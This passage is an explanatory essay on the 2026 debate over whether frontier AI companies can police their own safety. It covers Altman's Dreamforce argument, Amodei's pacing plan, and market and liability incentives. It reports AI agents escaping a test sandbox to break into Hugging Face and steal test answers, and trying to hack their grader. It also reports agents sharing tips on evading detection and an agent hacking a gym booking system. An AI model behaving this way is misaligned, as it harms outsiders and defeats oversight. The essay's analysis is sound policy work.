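# Can AI companies police their own safety? Sam Altman's September 2026 case and the replies to it

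## What led to the argument over trusting AI companies in September 2026?

In September 2026 the heads of the largest artificial intelligence (AI) companies disagreed in public over who should make sure their products are safe. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a business conference in San Francisco on 15 September that the world should trust the companies to do it. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia argued the same week that market forces already push companies toward safety. Their critics, from Senator Bernie Sanders on the left to Steve Bannon on the right, wanted outside oversight. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asked the question central to the dispute, whether the AI industry should "be permitted to police and regulate itself".

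### The companies and the terms

OpenAI makes ChatGPT, and its closest rival, Anthropic, makes Claude. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, and one of them, Dario Amodei, is its chief executive. Google's AI laboratory is Google DeepMind. Its co-founder Demis Hassabis ran it until early August 2026, when he became its chair and handed daily control to Koray Kavukcuoglu, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkish engineer named to lead Google DeepMind*. Elon Musk heads SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, and Zuckerberg's Meta, the owner of Facebook, also builds large models. Huang's Nvidia sells the chips that most of the industry uses to train such models.

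A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and a frontier lab is a company that builds such models. By 2026 these models could work as agents as well as answer questions. A person would set a task, and the model would carry it out on a computer on its own, sometimes for days and sometimes alongside thousands of copies of itself.

Alignment means getting a model to pursue what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is checking. This is hard because engineers train a model, largely by rewarding good results, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and it can learn to get the reward in ways they never wanted. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in an essay of 6 September that AI systems grow in training and that even their makers do not fully understand them, according to *Altman 对话 Benioff*, a report by the Chinese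 technology outlet TMTPost.

Under self-regulation, companies write, apply and enforce their own safety rules, individually or as an industry. A lab that regulates itself decides which tests a new model has to pass, runs them, interprets the results and chooses whether to go ahead. A drug company does much of this too, but it needs a government agency's approval before it can sell a new drug.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

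Hugging Face hosts AI models and data sets for developers to download. In mid-July 2026, the company announced that an AI agent, acting without a human operator, had broken into its systems. The agent had carried out tens of thousands of actions over a weekend, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), and Hugging Face could not say whose model the agent ran on.

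On 21 July OpenAI (2026) said that the models behind the attack on Hugging Face were its own. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use, and the other was a stronger research prototype. OpenAI had been testing how well they could attack computer systems, and it had deliberately loosened their safeguards to find the upper limit of their ability. The test ran in a closed environment without direct internet access. The models got out, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, broke into its production database and took them. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to attack Hugging Face.

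Security staff at both companies noticed the activity, and Hugging Face had stopped it on its own systems by the time OpenAI's team made contact. TMTPost reported that when Hugging Face's staff asked leading American models to analyse the traces of the attack, the models' safety filters blocked the requests because the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff finished the analysis with a Chinese open model on their own machines.

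The damage was small. Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part (Alspach, *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack*, 2026), but he called it "quite mind-blowing" that the models had done all this autonomously. OpenAI described the incident as unprecedented. It shut down the prototype, cut off its own researchers' access to it, and paused training runs to strengthen its safeguards. It also tightened the controls on its research systems, accepting some loss of speed. A week after its first statement, it added that the models had used accounts on four other online services during the intrusion, and a few more during other tests. Altman later told Fortune that the episode was OpenAI's biggest single wake-up call (*Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns*, 2026).

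Within about a week of OpenAI's statement, Anthropic announced that its models had also broken out of test environments and gained access to real computer systems without permission. Both companies paused some evaluations while they added monitoring. In *Dreamforce 2026 showed AI safety is the new big tech battleground*, Kelly (2026) lists Meta among the companies whose agents caused security incidents that summer.

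OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) followed on 26 August, with a technical report and a separate review by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. The most damaging finding was that OpenAI had seen models escaping their test environment in late May and had let the evaluation continue (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*). The company had therefore been warned, and could have stopped the evaluation, weeks before its models harmed an outsider, though to its credit it published this itself.

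The company also changed its explanation of the break-in, which it had first treated mainly as a security problem, a flaw in the test's containment. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, a running account of such cases, instead attributes the break-in to the models, which had resorted to misaligned strategies when the tasks were hard. Engineers can patch a flaw once they find it, but a model that will break rules to finish a task may look for another, and a more capable model is more likely to find one.

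Then an older case came to light. Rogue OpenAI agents had taken over a German programming wiki, made more than 15,000 edits and used it as a message board for tips on evading restrictions and detection. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that researchers discovered OpenAI had kept quiet about the incident. OpenAI's candour in August was therefore less reassuring than it might have been, because outsiders could now ask what else they had not been told.

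### A new model, a proof and a resignation

None of this slowed the release of stronger models. In early September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which its co-founder Greg Brockman greeted with "Welcome to the AGI era". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a loose term for AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Huang also called Astra AGI. Altman was more guarded about the label when Fortune asked him, and said the important thing was how capable the models had become.

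On 3 September Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, the victim of the July break-in, for about $12.9 billion. Nvidia's chief executive opposed new AI laws.

Five days later OpenAI disclosed that an unreleased system, stronger than Astra, had solved the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, a question about the equations that describe how fluids move. According to TMTPost, about 10,000 agents worked on it for some 88 hours, and Astra then spent about 17 hours on a formal, computer-checked verification. OpenAI said that the proof covers the version of the problem that allows an outside force on the fluid, and that it did not intend to claim the prize money. Altman had not expected such a result so soon. The disclosure also mattered for safety because it showed that OpenAI had a system well ahead of anything the public could examine.

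That same day, Tuesday 8 September, a researcher named Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, and he wrote that both companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability. Coxon warned that such systems would soon be able to "hack anything" and acquire real power, and that some people in the field thought the technology could threaten human life by the end of the decade. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

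Researchers had left both companies over safety before, and sceptics had long suspected that talk of doom was meant to make the products look all-powerful. Coxon denied that his post was a marketing stunt. His resignation stood out because Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and was staying in the job, wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Hubinger put the chance above 10% within the next decade. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he also said Anthropic had no plan yet. The 10% figure is a personal judgement that nobody can check against past cases, but it came from a man whose work is to prevent that outcome, at the company that had long pitched itself as the more responsible one.

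Politicians responded at once. Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. That week, Volker Türk, the United Nations human rights chief, urged governments to demand "cast-iron guarantees" on AI safety. With the midterm elections less than two months away, members of Congress pressed House Speaker Mike Johnson to keep the chamber in session and act.

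### Amodei's plan to "pace the frontier"

On Saturday 12 September, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay in which he wrote that AI companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing the risks can keep up.

One cause was that AI models had begun to help develop their successors, each of which is then better at developing the next. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. Anthropic reported in June that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its software, and that its average engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. It cautioned that this multiple almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. Amodei wrote that progress had been drastically faster since roughly the summer and that, left unchecked, it could outpace people's ability to understand and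 control the systems.

His other reason was the Hugging Face incident. The agents' behavior as a group alarmed him. They had attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves so that others could succeed, and tried to hack the program that graded them. He feared that in six to twelve months' time, a more capable swarm with the same tendencies could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He also said that the incident was not OpenAI's problem alone, and that every frontier company should act as if it had happened to them.

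Amodei had seen little value in earlier calls for a pause, such as the open letter of 2023. The models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone or to act coherently in the world, so researchers could have learned little from extra time with them. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in ways that researchers can study, and he believed that even one or two more years of such work could greatly reduce the risk. He defined pacing as companies taking the time to align and safeguard their models, and outsiders confirming that they have done so, while training and technical progress continue.

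The plan has three steps, and Amodei thought that they need not come strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives a team of independent evaluators, such as METR, standing access like that of an employee. The team checks whether the company keeps its safety commitments, reports incidents and helps to assess the training process as well as the finished model. Amodei's precedent is banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the bank.
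2. **Democratic coordination.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, beginning with those that serve everybody, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

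Anthropic committed itself to embedded evaluators immediately, whatever its rivals did. Nolan reported that the evaluators would have the same access as the company's own risk-assessment teams and could publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control. This goes well beyond self-assessment, but it is still voluntary, and Amodei called on governments to require the same of other frontier companies. The remaining steps depend on people Anthropic does not control. Amodei set a limit on those steps, writing that if American companies slowed down by more than their lead over Chinese projects, those projects would pull ahead.

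### The rivals' response

Musk and Altman endorsed Amodei's essay within hours of its publication at 10 a.m. Eastern time, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Musk, who had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, quoted the essay on X an hour after it appeared and wrote, "Dario is right". At 12:30 p.m. Altman posted, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." He also promised that OpenAI would bring in independent evaluators with employee-level access. In an interview released the same day, he said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company.

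Hassabis followed at 7 p.m., writing, "The details need working through, but the direction is correct." News reports counted Google DeepMind among the supporters because of this post, although Hassabis had stopped running the laboratory day to day five weeks earlier.

Four rivals who rarely agree had now endorsed the same essay, but it was less clear how much they had agreed to. Berkowitz noted that they still had to settle what "slow" and oversight meant. David Sacks, a technology investor and former Trump administration official, was suspicious and dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, the public would know that the whole thing was "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to get rules that suit the leading companies.

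Zuckerberg and Huang, two of the industry's most powerful men, were not among the supporters. Zuckerberg had not yet taken a public position on the essay. *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) described Huang as one of the loudest opponents of any slowdown.

Dreamforce, the annual conference of the business-software company Salesforce, opened in San Francisco on the morning of Tuesday 15 September, three days after the essay. Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive, was to share the opening keynote with Amodei, ostensibly to discuss the launch of a product called Claudeforce. Huang would appear later in the keynote, and Altman would speak at the end of the day.

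## What exactly did Altman claim?

Altman answered his critics at Dreamforce, in a conversation with Benioff before an audience of Salesforce's customers. Salesforce put a recording on YouTube, and news outlets quoted fragments of it, sometimes choosing different ones or joining them differently. Altman had endorsed Amodei's essay on X three days earlier, and an interview in which he discussed safety had come out the same day. The BBC nevertheless described the Dreamforce remarks as his first in public since Coxon's resignation, according to Constantin (2026), in *“The world is right to be afraid,” Sam Altman says*.

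### The argument in five steps

Altman was talking on a stage and did not set out a formal argument, but his remarks fit together as one:

1. The companies are able to build advanced AI safely. Altman was "very confident in our company's ability — our industry's ability — to do this safely", as Bloomberg quoted him in Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman ‘Confident’ Industry Can Police AI Safety* (2026).
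2. They will choose to do so. According to Martin (2026), in *Sam Altman says world should trust AI firms to keep technology safe*, he said that the world "should trust that we are going to do the right thing", both "because it's the right thing" and because "we feel the magnitude of this".
3. If they cannot keep "alignment and safety way ahead of capabilities", they will "slow down or stop".
4. A company should keep its AI safe whatever its rivals do.
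5. Some accidents will happen all the same, and companies should report them openly so that the industry can learn from each one.

The word "safely" allows for accidents as small as the one at Hugging Face, since Bloomberg paraphrases Altman as believing that companies can develop AI without significant harm to people at large. The claim also covers the whole industry. Altman knows what his own staff are doing, but he does not control Meta, SpaceXAI or Google DeepMind, and he presumably knows much less about their unreleased models. One careless company could cause significant harm, so he has no more reason to be confident in the industry than in its least careful company.

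Altman's reason for trusting the companies was moral. He said that the people in charge understand what is at stake and will act accordingly, whereas Zuckerberg and Huang argued that safety is profitable. A moral motive has the advantage that it would still apply if the safe choice lost money. But outsiders have only Altman's word that the people in charge have this motive, while they can study a company's incentives for themselves.

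The promise to slow down or stop addresses the possibility that Altman is wrong about the companies' ability, but reports word it differently. Martin has him saying that firms *would* slow down or stop, which is a commitment or at least a prediction. 赵's *Altman：AI行业能够应对安全风险，媒体报道方式令人失望*, a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, and Gizchina's *Sam Altman Says AI Accidents Are Unavoidable* (2026) have him saying that they *should* be prepared to, which is advice a company could ignore without breaking a promise.

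"Way ahead" is also hard to measure. Researchers can score a model's coding or mathematics on standard tests, but they have no comparable scale for alignment and no standard way to compare alignment with capability. Whether safety is far enough ahead is therefore a judgement, and in Altman's account the company makes it.

He gave Fortune a more demanding version in an interview published that same morning. He said OpenAI should not train or deploy a model unless it can make a credible safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model is safe enough. The case would have to cover whether people can control and monitor the model and whether it is aligned with what they intend. The Dreamforce version lets a company carry on until it sees that safety has fallen behind, while this one requires it to show that going ahead is safe before it begins. The rule applies to training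 as well as release, so it would have covered the prototype involved in the Hugging Face break-in. How much it restrains a company depends on who has to be convinced by the safety case.

The boldest part of Altman's argument is that he sets no conditions. According to Constantin's summary, he said that no company should make its safety depend on what its rivals do. Companies in a race tend to argue that slowing down alone would only hand the lead to somebody less careful, and Amodei's essay had made a similar argument about Chinese projects. Taken literally, Altman's position means that OpenAI would stop even if every competitor carried on, however much its business suffered. He may have meant only that each company should keep its basic precautions regardless of the competition.

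### Accidents and aviation

"I do think that some degree of accidents are unavoidable with new technology," Altman said, according to The News International's *Altman says AI accidents are coming* (2026). He called the Hugging Face break-in the worst accident OpenAI had seen and, in Gizchina's account, an alignment problem, which matches the explanation OpenAI had settled on by then. In Constantin's paraphrase, he also said the test involved an older model. That fits GPT-5.6 Sol, which Astra had since replaced as OpenAI's best public model, but it omits the stronger prototype that was also used in the test.

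Altman used aviation as his example of an industry that learns from its accidents. He wanted the AI industry to build "a good culture" of transparent accident reporting (translated from 赵's Chinese). Accounts of the event differ over who raised the comparison, but the evidence favours Altman. The News International, Gizchina and 赵 all credit him with it and treat the argument as his own, though none describes the exchange closely enough to rule out that Benioff mentioned aircraft first.

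Altman pointed to two US agencies. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft and licenses pilots, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes independently of the airlines and manufacturers. In 赵's account, Altman said that flying had become so safe because of a culture of reporting accidents, accumulated experience and oversight by federal agencies. He asked AI companies to copy the reporting. But the agencies are just as much a part of his example, and airlines cannot choose whether to answer to them.

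The steps make a better case than simply asking for trust, because each one is a backup if another fails. If the companies are less able than Altman thinks, the promise to stop should prevent the harm. If they stop too late, open reporting should prevent a repeat. But the company itself decides whether safety is still ahead, whether to stop and what to put in the accident report, and outsiders may learn of a problem only after something has gone wrong. Altman's promise on 12 September to admit independent evaluators would partly address this, since they could spot problems in time to prevent harm.

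### What the world is right to fear

The most widely quoted sentence of the day was "I think the world is right to be afraid of this", and outlets disagreed about what "this" referred to. Martin and The News International's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says world is 'right to be afraid'* (2026) both follow the BBC's account. They put the sentence straight after a remark about how AI could go wrong, which Altman said "doesn't take as much imagination as it used to". A reader of either report would assume he meant a disaster caused by the technology.

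Constantin gives a different sentence before "And I think the world is right to be afraid of this." In that sentence, Altman describes a real fear that some AI companies "could get too much power", exert undue influence on the economy and "push a worldview out on people".

This version is probably right, because it keeps the "And" that ties the sentence to the one before. In the reports that follow the BBC, "he said" separates the two quotations, and journalists often use those words to join remarks that a speaker made at different moments. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says ‘the world is right to be afraid’* (Moore, 2026), published the same day, also fits, because its headline goes on to specify fear of AI "influence". Altman may have used the phrase twice, but the simpler explanation is that he said it once, about the power of companies like his own.

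The other reading puts the sentence in the wrong context, but it doesn't badly misrepresent Altman's views. He told Benioff there were two big challenges. One was "a loss of control accident", or something else going seriously wrong, and the other was too much concentration of power. He said the industry had to find "a sort of narrow path". On 14 September, the day before Dreamforce, Wallstreetcn had already run a headline in which he named loss of control and monopoly as the worst outcomes.

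Altman's appeal to the companies' good motives is weakest against the fear he had just called justified, that a few companies will become too powerful. Trusting the companies would leave that power in their hands, and a company could push its worldview on the public while sincerely believing that it was doing the right thing. For people who worry instead that a model will escape its makers' control, it is at least relevant that those makers are competent and conscientious.

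### Did he say that the industry can police itself?

Deccan Chronicle ran Bloomberg's report under a headline about Altman's confidence that the industry "can police AI safety". Only the word "confident" was Altman's. Martin wrote that Altman considered AI companies capable of regulating themselves, and 赵 wrote that Altman thought they could improve their models safely without being compelled from outside. Both are paraphrases, and 赵's report is so similar to Bloomberg's that it may not be independent evidence of what Altman meant.

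In his quoted remarks, Altman made a narrower claim, that the companies are able to do this safely. Someone can believe that and still want regulation, if only for other companies. Huang told the same conference, "We don't need new laws or regulations", but Altman's quoted remarks don't go that far. He even gave governments a role in dealing with another technology. According to Zhao, he told Benioff that short online videos were dangerous, though not inherently evil, and that parents, companies and governments shared responsibility for them.

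Altman had once asked for much more from government. In May 2023 he told a US Senate subcommittee that regulation would be critical as models became more powerful. He proposed a new federal agency that would license the most capable models and could withdraw a company's licence if it broke the safety rules. He also wanted independent experts to check that companies complied. Under that plan, a frontier lab would have needed the agency's permission to operate, so it could not have policed itself.

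Congress did not act on Altman's testimony. In an interview published by Axios on 3 September 2026, he said he had expected lawmakers to create a "basic framework" for advanced AI after he testified. He suggested that they had struggled to keep up with the technology and to find a way to regulate it without slowing innovation. His appeal for trust twelve days later therefore looks partly like a response to the absence of law. If no regulator exists, the public has to rely mostly on the companies' own restraint for now.

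In the same interview, Altman was much less confident than he would be with Benioff. According to The Next Web's *Altman sells startup optimism days after warning of ‘sobering’ AI*, he said that the next generation of models would be "sobering for everybody" and that "we are just sailing in unknown waters". At Dreamforce he said, "We will get it right." These statements are compatible if his confidence rests on the companies' willingness to stop, since they can stop without knowing what lies ahead. They are harder to reconcile if he meant that the companies already know how to make the coming models safe.

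He also told Axios that he suspected "we are going to be paced by" progress on alignment and safety. The Next Web reads this as a promise to release models more slowly than their abilities would allow. But Altman said only that he suspected this, so the remark could equally be a forecast that safety problems will delay OpenAI whether it likes it or not. The Next Web also argues that OpenAI's warnings serve its interests, because a company that warns about its own products is harder to legislate against. This is an inference about motive, and the warnings could be both useful to OpenAI and true. Axios disclosed that it has a licensing and technology agreement with OpenAI, and says it keeps its editorial independence.

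By mid-September, Altman had told Fortune that the labs should share standards for how they develop, test, monitor and align their models, and that the United States and China should cooperate on safety rules even while they compete. Chris Lehane, an OpenAI executive, had said the week before Dreamforce that the company was working on such standards with other labs, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind. He called it "a voluntary effort now, with or without government support". Shared standards would improve on each company's private judgement, since a lab that departed from them would at least have to explain itself to its peers. But as long as the standards are voluntary, they are still self-regulation.

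"The industry can police itself" is a fair summary of the argument Altman made to Benioff, in which the companies make every decision and nobody outside them can overrule them, but it misstates his views on regulation. He did not tell the audience that laws were unnecessary, and OpenAI has supported part of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress to regulate frontier AI. The real change since 2023, when he wanted companies to get permission from a government agency, is that he now asks the public to trust the companies while no such agency exists.

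### October: accepting some bad outcomes

In an interview that Politico published on 4 October, less than three weeks after Dreamforce, Altman said that people would have to accept "some bad things" if they wanted the benefits of AI, according to *Sam Altman says people need to accept 'some bad things'* (Wheatley, 2026). He would not take a bargain that ruled out every major hack, every scam and every other misuse, because he expected people to do "orders of magnitude more" good than harm with the technology. Restrictions tight enough to prevent all the harm could also keep people from the most useful tools.

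Altman said that there was "a lot of daylight" between him and Amodei on regulation. *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"* (Stanciuc, 2026) also reports a gap between the two companies. Altman described people who believe that AI is so dangerous that "a single lab in San Francisco" should hold it and hand out the benefits, and he called that "a completely unacceptable trade-off". But Amodei had not proposed this in his September essay, which set out a plan for every frontier company. Altman was either answering somebody else or making Amodei's position sound more extreme than it was.

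The two men were closer on whether to slow AI development. In *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI benefits justify accepting some risks*, Revell (2026) presents the interview as a rejection of Anthropic's call for slower development. But Wheatley, who quotes Altman at greater length, reports that Altman agreed the industry should cooperate to slow development of the most advanced models. Altman supported tough regulation in some areas and a "lighter-touch" approach overall.

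This is in tension with what he had told Fortune in September, that OpenAI would "not put the world in harm's way" to reach the benefits. His answer is to separate ordinary harm from catastrophe. He told Politico that regulation should identify the "really catastrophic risks" and guard against those, while leaving people free to experiment. Kanchwala, in *'Some Harm Is an Acceptable Price for AI's Benefits'*, reports that OpenAI still rejects extreme risks, including a serious loss of control over AI systems. The accidents Altman had discussed with Benioff at Dreamforce involved models that misbehave on their own, whereas the harms he was ready to accept in October mostly involved people who use AI to cheat or attack others.

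The October position follows from the two fears Altman had described at Dreamforce. Letting only a careful few control powerful AI lowers the risk of misuse but gives those few more power. Altman would rather spread the technology widely and accept more everyday harm. This preference is coherent, and many people who dislike concentrated power might share it. But the victims of a scam or a hack do not get to choose this trade-off, and they may get little of the benefit that is supposed to make up for their loss.

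It also makes the September claim harder to test. Bloomberg had understood Altman to mean that companies could develop AI without significant harm to people at large. But a major hack could hurt millions, and in October he declined to rule one out. Amodei feared a swarm of agents that would also do its damage by hacking, and Altman would presumably call that catastrophic. Under the arrangement Altman described to Benioff, the company that built the model would decide how much risk is too much in the cases between those two.

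## Do customers and lawsuits give AI companies enough reason to be safe?

Altman asked people to trust the companies' motives. On the day Altman spoke at Dreamforce, Zuckerberg posted an argument on X that depends much less on trust. He argued that labs will make their models safe out of self-interest, because customers avoid models that misbehave and courts make labs pay for the harm they cause.

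### The argument from self-interest

Zuckerberg (2026) wrote, "People won't want to use agents that are misaligned with them." He expected trust and alignment to become the main differences between labs' agents, so any lab that neglected alignment would fall behind. He added that labs face "significant liability if their models cause harm". He said Meta had held back its Muse agent for several months to work on safety and security, without first asking rivals to do the same. He recommended that labs use independent evaluators and devote most of their computing power to serving people rather than racing toward recursive self-improvement. A lab can do all of this alone, and ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) presents his post as a break with the joint slowdown that Amodei had proposed.

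The argument about customers is stronger than it may look. An agent may read its user's email, spend the user's money or change a company's software, and few people will give that kind of access to a program they don't trust. The faults that annoy customers are also related to the dangerous ones. The models that broke into Hugging Face were cheating on a hard test, and a programmer whose agent fakes a test result instead of fixing the bug has met a milder form of the same fault. A lab that trains this fault out of its models wins customers, and the same training also gives the public some protection. This incentive works every day and doesn't depend on legislators understanding the technology.

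Huang took a similar view at Dreamforce, where he said, "We don't need any new laws" (Stanciuc (2026), *“We don't need any new laws,” Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*). He thought companies should pause if they notice that a product is unsafe and otherwise "run as fast as they can", Quiroz-Gutierrez reports. He also said that market forces already exist to keep products safe, and that a company should time its releases so that the market will accept what it sells (鲍 (2026), *黄仁勋：AI安全无需新立法，市场力量已足够*, Wallstreetcn).

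Huang went into more detail on Ezra Klein's New York Times podcast on 23 September. *'Don't ship the product'* (Dina, 2026) reports that he said the break-in had exposed two engineering problems. The first was containment, since testers have to isolate their agents properly, and the second was alignment, by which he meant limiting how a program may pursue its goal. He also said that companies that ship unsafe products face civil and possibly criminal liability, and that if labs cannot contain their experiments, "we have to shut the labs down". That is harsher than anything Altman had proposed, though it is hard to see who could shut down a lab quickly without a new law.

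Benioff, who interviewed both Huang and Altman at Dreamforce, gave Fortune his own view on 15 September, which the magazine's headline fairly summarised as "Regulate yourselves or get sued" (Herrera, 2026, *Salesforce's Marc Benioff to AI industry*). He declined to say whether governments should regulate AI companies, but said that product liability law could hold them to account, much as it does carmakers when a vehicle malfunctions. He also wanted companies to be responsible "before people are hurt". A claim for damages comes after somebody has been hurt, so lawsuits can protect people beforehand only if the threat of them looks large and likely enough to change what a company does.

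### What customers pay for

Zuckerberg wrote about agents that are misaligned with *their users*. A Meta manifesto, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *When an AI Manifesto Runs Into Reality*, similarly defines alignment as ensuring that agents share "a person's goals and values, not our company's". Altman had said at Dreamforce that people were afraid of AI companies pushing a worldview on them, and an agent that is aligned with its user offers some protection against that.

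But the same article raises the problem of users who value bullying, harassment or misinformation. If alignment means only obedience to the user, such an agent will help them. A fraudster will pay for a model that is good at fraud and will see any refusal as a defect.

An AI agent can harm other people even when its user isn't malicious. 404 Media's *Mark Zuckerberg Posts Deranged 6,500 Word Essay About Giving Everyone AI Superintelligence* mentions an Australian man who asked his agent to sign him up for gym classes. The agent got him his classes by hacking the gym's reservation system and cancelling the bookings of other people, who were not the agent's customers.

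Economists call a cost like this an externality because it falls on someone outside the deal. Arthur Pigou gave the classic account in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), arguing that a business does too much of an activity when it does not bear the full cost. Customer demand cannot correct this by itself because the people who suffer the cost are not the ones deciding whether to buy.

The Hugging Face break-in is an even harder case for Zuckerberg's argument, because the models were in a test and no customer was using them. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI said that the incident had not affected customer data, how its products worked or whether its service was available, so its customers had little direct reason to leave. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable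 Relief* (2026) alleges that OpenAI puts safeguards on the models it releases but deliberately omits or removes them during experiments and training. OpenAI had a technical reason to loosen them for the July test, but the alleged pattern is also what one would expect from a company whose customers see only the finished product.

Even customers who care about strangers have trouble acting on that concern, because they cannot inspect a lab's training runs or incident log, and a model may behave well in front of them and badly elsewhere. "Only [tech] companies know what's going on in their lab," Benioff told Herrera. He was arguing that companies should hold themselves responsible, but his point also gives us reason to doubt that customers can hold them responsible.

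Huang told Klein that Nvidia puts about 80% of its effort into verification and 20% into design, while most labs today put 80% into capability. The difference makes sense, because a faulty chip hurts the company that bought it, and that company can send it back. Huang expects the labs to end up putting most of their effort into verification too. They may, but by his own rough estimate, the incentives that he and Zuckerberg rely on had not yet led most of them to do so.

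Anthropic has also warned investors that additional safety testing could affect its competitive position. The warning appears in its prospectus, the document a company must file before it sells shares to the public, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). This is some evidence against Zuckerberg's prediction, because more testing would be a selling point if customers reliably rewarded safety.

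### When the damage is bigger than the company

Liability is supposed to deal with the harm that customers ignore. If a company has to pay for the losses it causes strangers, it will take care to avoid them. For this to work, the company must be able to pay and must expect a court to make it pay.

Suppose a company worth $1 trillion can release a model now or test it for longer. Releasing early earns an extra $5 billion but adds a 0.1% chance of a disaster that costs $10 trillion. Society's expected loss is 0.1% of $10 trillion, or $10 billion, which is twice the gain. But the company can lose at most the $1 trillion it is worth, so its own expected loss is 0.1% of that, or $1 billion. It therefore expects to be $4 billion better off if it releases the model early.

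Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, analysed this situation in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A party is judgment proof if it cannot pay in full for the harm it may cause. This describes an uninsured driver with no savings, and also a trillion-dollar company that could cause a ten-trillion-dollar loss. Shavell showed that such parties have too little reason to take care and too much reason to engage in risky activities.

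Early release stops being worthwhile for society once the added risk of disaster exceeds 0.05%, but the company has a financial reason to wait only if that risk exceeds 0.5%. If the disaster would cost $100 trillion, society's limit falls to 0.005% while the company's stays at 0.5%. The threat of a lawsuit therefore becomes less adequate as the possible harm grows, and after human extinction, the outcome Hubinger fears, nobody would be left to bring one.

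With smaller harms, the problem is that the company may not be held liable. Suppose early release instead adds a 10% chance of causing $100 billion of damage, which the company could afford to pay. Society's expected loss is again $10 billion. If the company is sure to be held liable, it expects to lose $10 billion to gain $5 billion, so it waits. If it has only a one-in-four chance of being held liable, its expected loss is $2.5 billion, so it releases early.

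| Added risk from early release | Chance of being held liable | Extra profit | Society's expected loss | Company's expected loss | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% chance of $10 trillion harm | Certain | $5 billion | $10 billion | $1 billion | Releases |
| 10% chance of $100 billion harm | Certain | $5 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion | Waits |
| 10% chance of $100 billion harm | One in four | $5 billion | $10 billion | $2.5 billion | Releases |

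The one-in-four figure is invented, but a company can escape paying in many ways. Victims may not know whom to sue. Hugging Face, for example, could not at first say whose model had attacked it. Victims may also prefer to settle for a small sum, or may fail to prove that the company was careless.

Courts could in principle make up for this by awarding larger damages. If only one case in four succeeds, a company that loses should pay four times the harm, or $400 billion, which brings its expected loss back to $10 billion. A company worth $1 trillion could pay the $400 billion. Larger damages would not help with the $10 trillion disaster, because damages equal to the harm would already exceed what the company is worth.

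Real executives may well be more cautious than the company in the example. A disaster would end their careers and perhaps their lives, and some of them would also want to avoid harming others. These are good reasons to be careful, but relying on them means relying on the character of the people in charge. Altman asked the public for that trust, and Zuckerberg's argument was meant to make it unnecessary.

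Insurance could give AI companies another reason to be careful, because an insurer that has to pay for a disaster will charge a careless lab more and may insist on inspecting it. But full cover for the $10 trillion disaster would cost at least $10 billion, its expected loss, while the company values its own loss at only $1 billion. Shavell also pointed out that parties that cannot pay for the harm they may cause have less reason to insure against it. A law could require them to buy insurance, if anyone would sell it. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that a catastrophic incident could create losses beyond insurers' capacity or expertise.

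Some insurers have been trying to avoid covering much smaller AI risks. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer business policies that exclude liabilities arising from AI. An exclusion might make the AI company or its customer more careful, since one of them would have to bear the loss. But it also removes the insurer, the one private party with both the money and the motive to check on them.

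### Suing over an AI agent

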